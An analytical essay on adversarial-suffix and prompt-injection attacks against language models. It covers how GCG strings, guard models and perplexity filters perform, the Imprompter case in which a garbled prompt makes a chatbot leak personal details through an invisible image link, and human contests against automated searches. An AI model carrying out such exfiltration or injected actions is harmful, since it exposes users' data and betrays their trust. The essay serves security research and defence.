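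Jain and colleagues mention two reasons to doubt that a better detector would change this. Attackers eventually defeated the detectors proposed for altered images, even when the detector's details were secret. A theoretical result also suggests that building a strong detector is about as hard as building a model that resists the attacks. They still thought that filters might withstand attacks better for text than they had for images, because searching through text takes much more computation.

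An operator can defend against these attacks without detecting the unreadable string. The usual suffix attack leaves the harmful request in plain words, so a guard model can flag the request itself. In tests by Du and colleagues, the five attacks succeeded 53% of the time on average with no defence, 36% with a perplexity filter, about 25% with Llama Guard, and almost never with either of two newer guard models, GuardReasoner and WildGuard. WildGuard added more than two seconds to each reply and GuardReasoner more than ten, compared with a tenth of a second for the perplexity filter. *Logit-Gap Steering* found that a guard on the model's replies cut success by 50 to 60 percentage points, even though its suffixes passed the perplexity filter.

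Guard models are also language models, and attackers can optimise against them. Some of the GCG suffixes in Alshaalan and Rodrigues's collection were designed to fool Llama Guard as well as the chatbot. If a prompt were entirely nonsense, a guard would have no readable request to flag, but it could still check the chatbot's reply.

To reduce the defect itself, a developer has to change the model. Du and colleagues fine-tune it so that a search for suffixes tends either to get stuck on strings that don't work or to settle on strings containing rare marker tokens, which a simple check can recognise. They report an average success rate of 1% (their abstract says "below 0.01%", apparently confusing the proportion 0.01 with a percentage). But they count an attack as stopped if the prompt contains a marker, even if the model complies. They recorded 124 harmful replies in 1,500 attempts, 109 of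 them to prompts with markers. By that count, fine-tuning cut the rate of harmful replies from 53% to about 8%, and the marker check, which is itself a filter, accounts for the remaining drop to 1%.

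## Which attackers would use an unreadable prompt

Whether an attacker can use an unreadable prompt depends largely on who sees the text before the model does. An attacker who types the prompt into a chatbot has nobody to deceive, but someone who finds a line of nonsense in a stranger's email may delete the message. By contrast, a perplexity filter scores a garbled string the same way whoever sent it.

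Carlini and colleagues distinguished malicious users, who need no stealth, from third parties, who may face stricter limits. Third parties' situations vary, because the victim may handle the planted text or never look at it. Researchers testing a model may have no particular attacker in mind.

| Setting | Who sees the string before the model | What unreadability does |
|---|---|---|
| A user wants a forbidden answer | The user | Nothing, unless the company filters prompts |
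| A third party plants text in an email or web page that the victim also reads | Probably the victim | Arouses suspicion |
| A victim copies a prompt from a website and pastes it into a chatbot | The victim | Hides what the prompt is for |
| An AI agent opens messages and files by itself | Nobody | Nothing, unless the operator filters inputs |
| A researcher wants to know the worst a model can do | The researcher | Nothing |

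Malicious users may want things other than forbidden information. Geiping and colleagues used GCG to make a Llama 2 chat model reveal its operator's hidden instructions, and to make it write without stopping, which would waste the operator's computing power. Neither attack requires anyone to find the string plausible. Another of their strings made the model promise a full refund. A customer who tried that on a shop's chatbot might not get the money, because the shop would see the nonsense in the transcript when the customer claimed the refund.

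### When the victim handles the string

Nonsense can also help an attacker by hiding a prompt's purpose from the person who uses it. In *Imprompter*, Fu, Li and colleagues (2024) imagine a job applicant, Alice, who wants a chatbot to polish her cover letter. She searches a prompt marketplace, a website where people share prompts, and finds a garbled string that supposedly does the job. She pastes it into Mistral's chatbot LeChat along with her letter. The reply is empty, so she assumes the prompt doesn't work and tries another.

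In fact, the string makes the model pick out Alice's personal details and write them into the web address of an image. When her browser tries to load the image, it sends that address, including her details, to the attacker's server. Alice sees nothing because the image is a single transparent pixel. She would hardly have pasted the prompt if these instructions had been in plain English. Willison, in *This prompt can make an AI chatbot identify and extract personal details*, also thinks people are easier to trick when they cannot tell that a prompt is meant to steal their data.

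Fu and colleagues made the strings with a version of GCG that started from a roughly worded description of the attacker's aim and moved away from readable English. They developed the strings on open models, then tried them on commercial products that apparently used close relatives of those models, which is an easy case for transfer. On LeChat, the string always triggered the image request, and about 80% of the details sent were correct. The success rate of nearly 80% in the abstract measures the accuracy of the stolen data, not how many people would paste such a string.

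The search did more to disguise the attack than to make it work. In one test on an open Mistral model, where the aim was to steal keywords from the conversation, the starting text already produced a correctly formed request 73% of the time, compared with 90% for the finished string. The finished string was harder for a person to understand, but its perplexity had risen from 348 to 5,413, which made it easier for a perplexity filter to detect.

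Fu and colleagues concede that a reader can make out some of the string's purpose, but they say this is possible only for someone who already knows what it does. They also deliberately chose a web address that doesn't look like one. According to Willison, Mistral has since blocked this route by restricting which images LeChat can load. That also protects users from readable versions of the attack, and it doesn't require the model to resist the string.

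Geiping and colleagues asked Llama 2 to translate a string of Chinese characters that GCG had chosen and that made no sense in Chinese. Instead of a translation, the model returned a web link that the researchers had picked in advance. In an attack, the link could lead to a malicious site. A Chinese speaker would see at once that something was wrong with the text, but a user who can't read Chinese would have no reason to be suspicious.

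### When nobody reads the string

Geiping and colleagues argue that these attacks become more serious when a model can take actions. If someone gets a travel company's chatbot to do their homework, the company loses little. An assistant that manages email could do much more damage if a malicious message made it copy the whole inbox to the sender and then delete the evidence. The owner might never open that message, so it wouldn't matter how strange it looked.

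If nobody looks at the message, though, being unreadable doesn't help, and the attacker can write the instruction in plain English without running a search. Rando and colleagues say that most prompt injections rely on handwritten instructions, and that these often work. An optimised string is worth the trouble only if it succeeds more often or gets past a filter that would catch the plain version. In the tests by Hofer and colleagues, GCG's strings rarely worked on the commercial agents, so there is little sign yet of such an advantage on leading models.

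### The case for cheaper methods

In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (2022), Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues argue that attackers use simple tactics against machine-learning systems, and that companies have therefore given little priority to defences against sophisticated attacks. The idea came partly from a seminar in July 2022, where several people from industry said much the same thing: "Real attackers guess".

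Apruzzese and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports, for real incidents in which someone had used adversarial examples or computed gradients, and found none. They then asked a security company for data from its phishing detector, which uses deep learning to recognise fake websites. In July 2022 the detector had been unsure about some 9,000 phishing pages. The vast majority looked unlike anything in its training data. The researchers examined a few of the others and found decades-old tricks.

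Apruzzese and colleagues also studied a 2021 contest in which teams had to get phishing pages past a detector in as few attempts as possible, without seeing how it worked. The winners needed 320 attempts and the third-placed team 608, and both relied only on their own knowledge of phishing. The third-placed team submitted its solution first and the winners submitted last, so the number of attempts was a poor guide to how long the work took. Apruzzese and colleagues complain that researchers usually count attempts and ignore human effort. Of 88 papers on attacks and defences for machine learning at leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021, only three gave any cost in money.

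Most real systems also contain more than one model. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues note in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* that researchers often study a model in isolation, while companies use it as one part of a larger system. Apruzzese and colleagues describe Facebook's spam detection as having several layers, each combining machine learning with other techniques, and a spammer has to get past all of them. An attacker who fools one model in such a system with an unreadable prompt may still achieve nothing.

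None of this early evidence concerns chatbots, but the economic argument carries over. Suppose an attacker spends F on preparing a prompt and c on each attempt, the prompt works with probability p, and it succeeds n times before the company blocks it. The average cost of a success is

F/n + c/p

In an invented example, an attacker spends $50 searching for a suffix that works one time in 20, and each attempt costs one cent. Ten successes cost an average of $5.20 each, and 1,000 successes cost an average of 25 cents each. A jailbreak that is copied free from a forum and works one time in ten costs ten cents per success from the start. Using a suffix on a large scale therefore doesn't automatically make it worthwhile. Scale spreads the cost of the search over more successes, but the suffix must also work more often than the copied jailbreak to become cheaper. If it worked one time in five, it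 would become cheaper after 1,000 successes.

Considering the attacker's access gives another reason to doubt that attackers would use suffixes. Someone with the model's weights can fine-tune it instead, while someone without them has to rely on a suffix optimised on another model also working on the target. Attackers may also have simpler options, since in the experience of Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft, simple techniques often did as well as gradient-based ones.

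An attacker can search for unreadable strings without gradients. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) considers an attacker who works much as GCG does but picks changes at random and keeps the best. The target in that study is a program that detects malicious files, but Boreiko and colleagues found that random searches also work on language models. So real attackers might optimise their prompts even if they never compute gradients.

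Searches are also getting cheaper, and a trained generator can write new suffixes without a search. This lowers F in the formula and makes it easier to replace a string once a company blocks it. But other methods are getting cheaper too, and attackers will care about the difference in cost.

### People against automated searches

Rando and colleagues claim that people still find better attacks on language models than automated searches do. With image classifiers, by contrast, a simple program could adjust the pixels far more effectively than a person could. Many successful attacks on chatbots use role-play, long conversations or persuasion, which Rando and colleagues say are hard to express as a number for a program to minimise.

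Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, had people and programs attack 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Most of the papers introducing those defences had reported attack success rates near zero. Nasr and colleagues adapted their attacks to each defence and succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. They also held a contest in which more than 500 people competed for $20,000 in prizes by planting text to make an AI agent do something its user hadn't asked for, such as sending an email.

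In 29 scenarios, the researchers could compare the contestants directly with an automated search:

| Attacker | Scenarios with at least one success |
|---|---|
| All contestants together | 100% |
| Best contestant who tried all 29 | 75% |
| Automated search | 69% |

The 100% figure favours the human contestants, because it counts a scenario as a success if any one of possibly hundreds of them succeeded, while the search got a single run of up to 800 attempts. Nasr and colleagues expect that several runs would have raised the search's score considerably. The best contestant beat the search by only about two scenarios, and the search beat the other two people who had tried all 29. Contestants also put more effort into some scenarios than others. The result is evidence that a large group of motivated people finds attacks that one run of a program misses, but it is weaker evidence on whether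 an individual attacker should prefer to work by hand.

Most attempts by people failed. In the contest's published results for GPT-5 Mini, between 0.2% and 1.4% of submissions succeeded, depending on the task, the defence and the model's reasoning setting. At 0.2%, one success takes 500 attempts on average. Writing that many prompts by hand is slow, so an attacker who wants to keep trying has good reason to automate.

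Automated search can also produce readable prompts. The search in this comparison used a language model to write its attempts, and the successful examples that Nasr and colleagues print are mostly readable notices and instructions. On four models with no added defence, it succeeded in 75 to 100% of cases. Among the successful cases, the median number of attempts before the first success was between 13 and 58. A standard GCG run tries far more, 256,000 suffixes, but the numbers are not strictly comparable, because GCG's trials take little compute and run on the attacker's own copy of a model, and one suffix may work on many requests. Even so, the ability to automate is no longer a reason to choose unreadable prompts over readable ones.

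The study provides much less evidence about GCG itself. The researchers describe current gradient-based attacks as unreliable and generally recommend other methods, but they ran GCG against only one of the 12 defences, where it succeeded 96% of the time, compared with 98% for a method that trained a language model to write attacks. Neither GCG nor any other gradient-based search took part in the comparison with people, so the contest doesn't show how people would do against a well-tuned search for unreadable strings.

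Both unreadable and readable attacks succeeded against Meta-SecAlign-70B, one of the defended models. In *Claudini*, the best unreadable strings made it write "Hacked" in all 50 tests. Nasr and colleagues' search for readable prompts succeeded in 96% of cases, each of which required the agent to carry out an action. The tasks and the attackers' access differed, so the two rates do not show which attack is stronger. An attacker who can succeed with readable text would need some other reason to use unreadable text.

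### What incident reports can show

The search of the AI Incident Database is the most direct evidence on what criminals do, but Apruzzese and colleagues presented it in February 2023, five months before GCG appeared, so it can't show whether anyone has used an adversarial suffix since then. On a slide near the end of their talk, they ask whether real attackers compute gradients and answer "We cannot prove it (yet)", which is more cautious than the title.

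Later writers have repeated the claim without adding incidents of their own. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), a paper on programs that detect intruders on computer networks, cites Apruzzese and colleagues as saying there is no concrete evidence of a real attacker using gradients to avoid detection. Rando and colleagues and Nasr and colleagues base their claims about people on experiments and contests, which show what works but not what criminals have used. This evidence does not establish whether any criminal attack in 2025 or 2026 used optimised unreadable strings.

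A database with no such cases would be only weak evidence that attackers never use these strings. Suppose each use independently had a 1% chance of being recorded in the database with its method correctly identified. The probability of finding no cases after N uses would then be 0.99ᴺ, which is about 61% for 50 uses but less than 1% for 500. An empty database would therefore be strong evidence against widespread use, but attackers could still be using the strings occasionally.

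The 1% is a guess, and the true figure probably differs between settings. A person who jailbreaks a chatbot at home has no reason to report it, and the company may be the only other party with a record. Alice wouldn't know that her details had been stolen, so she wouldn't report the theft. An investigator with access to the logs, though, would recognise a garbled string more easily than a politely worded trick. If investigators had examined the logs of many attacks and found only readable prompts, that would be much better evidence than an empty public database.

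Demonstrations by researchers don't show whether real attackers would use unreadable prompts. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviews cases that others had presented as real-world attacks on machine learning. In some of them, academics had attacked real products without malice, and it was unclear who else would want to. *Imprompter* also describes an attack by academics on a real product, but criminals would have a clear motive to copy it because stolen personal details are useful to them. It shows that the attack was possible on LeChat in 2024, but not whether a thief would have chosen it over an ordinary phishing email.

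### Looking for the worst case

Researchers who want to know how badly a model can behave have little reason to care who would use an unreadable prompt. Carlini and colleagues, who mostly had this aim, compare such work to safety checks on other neural networks, where engineers would like a mathematical proof that a system never fails. When they can't get a proof, adversarial examples at least give a lower bound on the number of errors.

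The same reasoning explains why a tester might include unreadable prompts even if other attacks usually do better. Let W be the share of harmful requests for which some working prompt exists. If a tester tries several attacks on N requests, and at least one attack works on M of them, then

W ≥ M/N

Running another attack can raise this bound but never lower it. When Nasr and colleagues tested two attacks on the same defence, GCG succeeded 96% of the time and the trained attacker 98%. If both attacks faced the same requests, together they succeeded on between 98% and 100% of them, depending on how much their failures overlapped. An attack with a much lower success rate would still be worth running if it worked on requests where the others failed.

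Computing time also matters less to a tester. A criminal may give up if an attack needs a day on a cluster of processors, but Nasr and colleagues say that a defence should not count as secure if such an attack breaks it. They also warn against testing with a fixed list of old attack strings, since a developer may have trained the model on them. A tester has to run the search again on each new model and adapt it to the defence.

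GCG alone would be a poor test of the worst case. Rando and colleagues see it as a serious problem that the strongest attacks now often come from people, because researchers can't rely on a program to find the worst input. Yet expert testers are expensive, and a company may release several models a year. A search for unreadable strings costs less to repeat, and it may find inputs that a person would never think to type.

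There is also a theoretical reason to expect such inputs. Geiping and colleagues cite a 2023 result by Wolf and colleagues that, under certain assumptions, if a model has any chance of behaving in some way, a long enough prompt exists that will make it do so, despite safety training. The result doesn't show that anyone could find the prompt, or that it would be unreadable. But it suggests that testers should ask how hard a working prompt is to find, not only whether one exists.

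The rarest failures matter more when they could do more damage. A developer may reasonably accept a chatbot that insults someone once in a million conversations. But Carlini and colleagues mention researchers who believe that a sufficiently advanced, unaligned model could threaten humanity. If those researchers are right, a single input that made such a model misbehave could be devastating, however strange the input looked.
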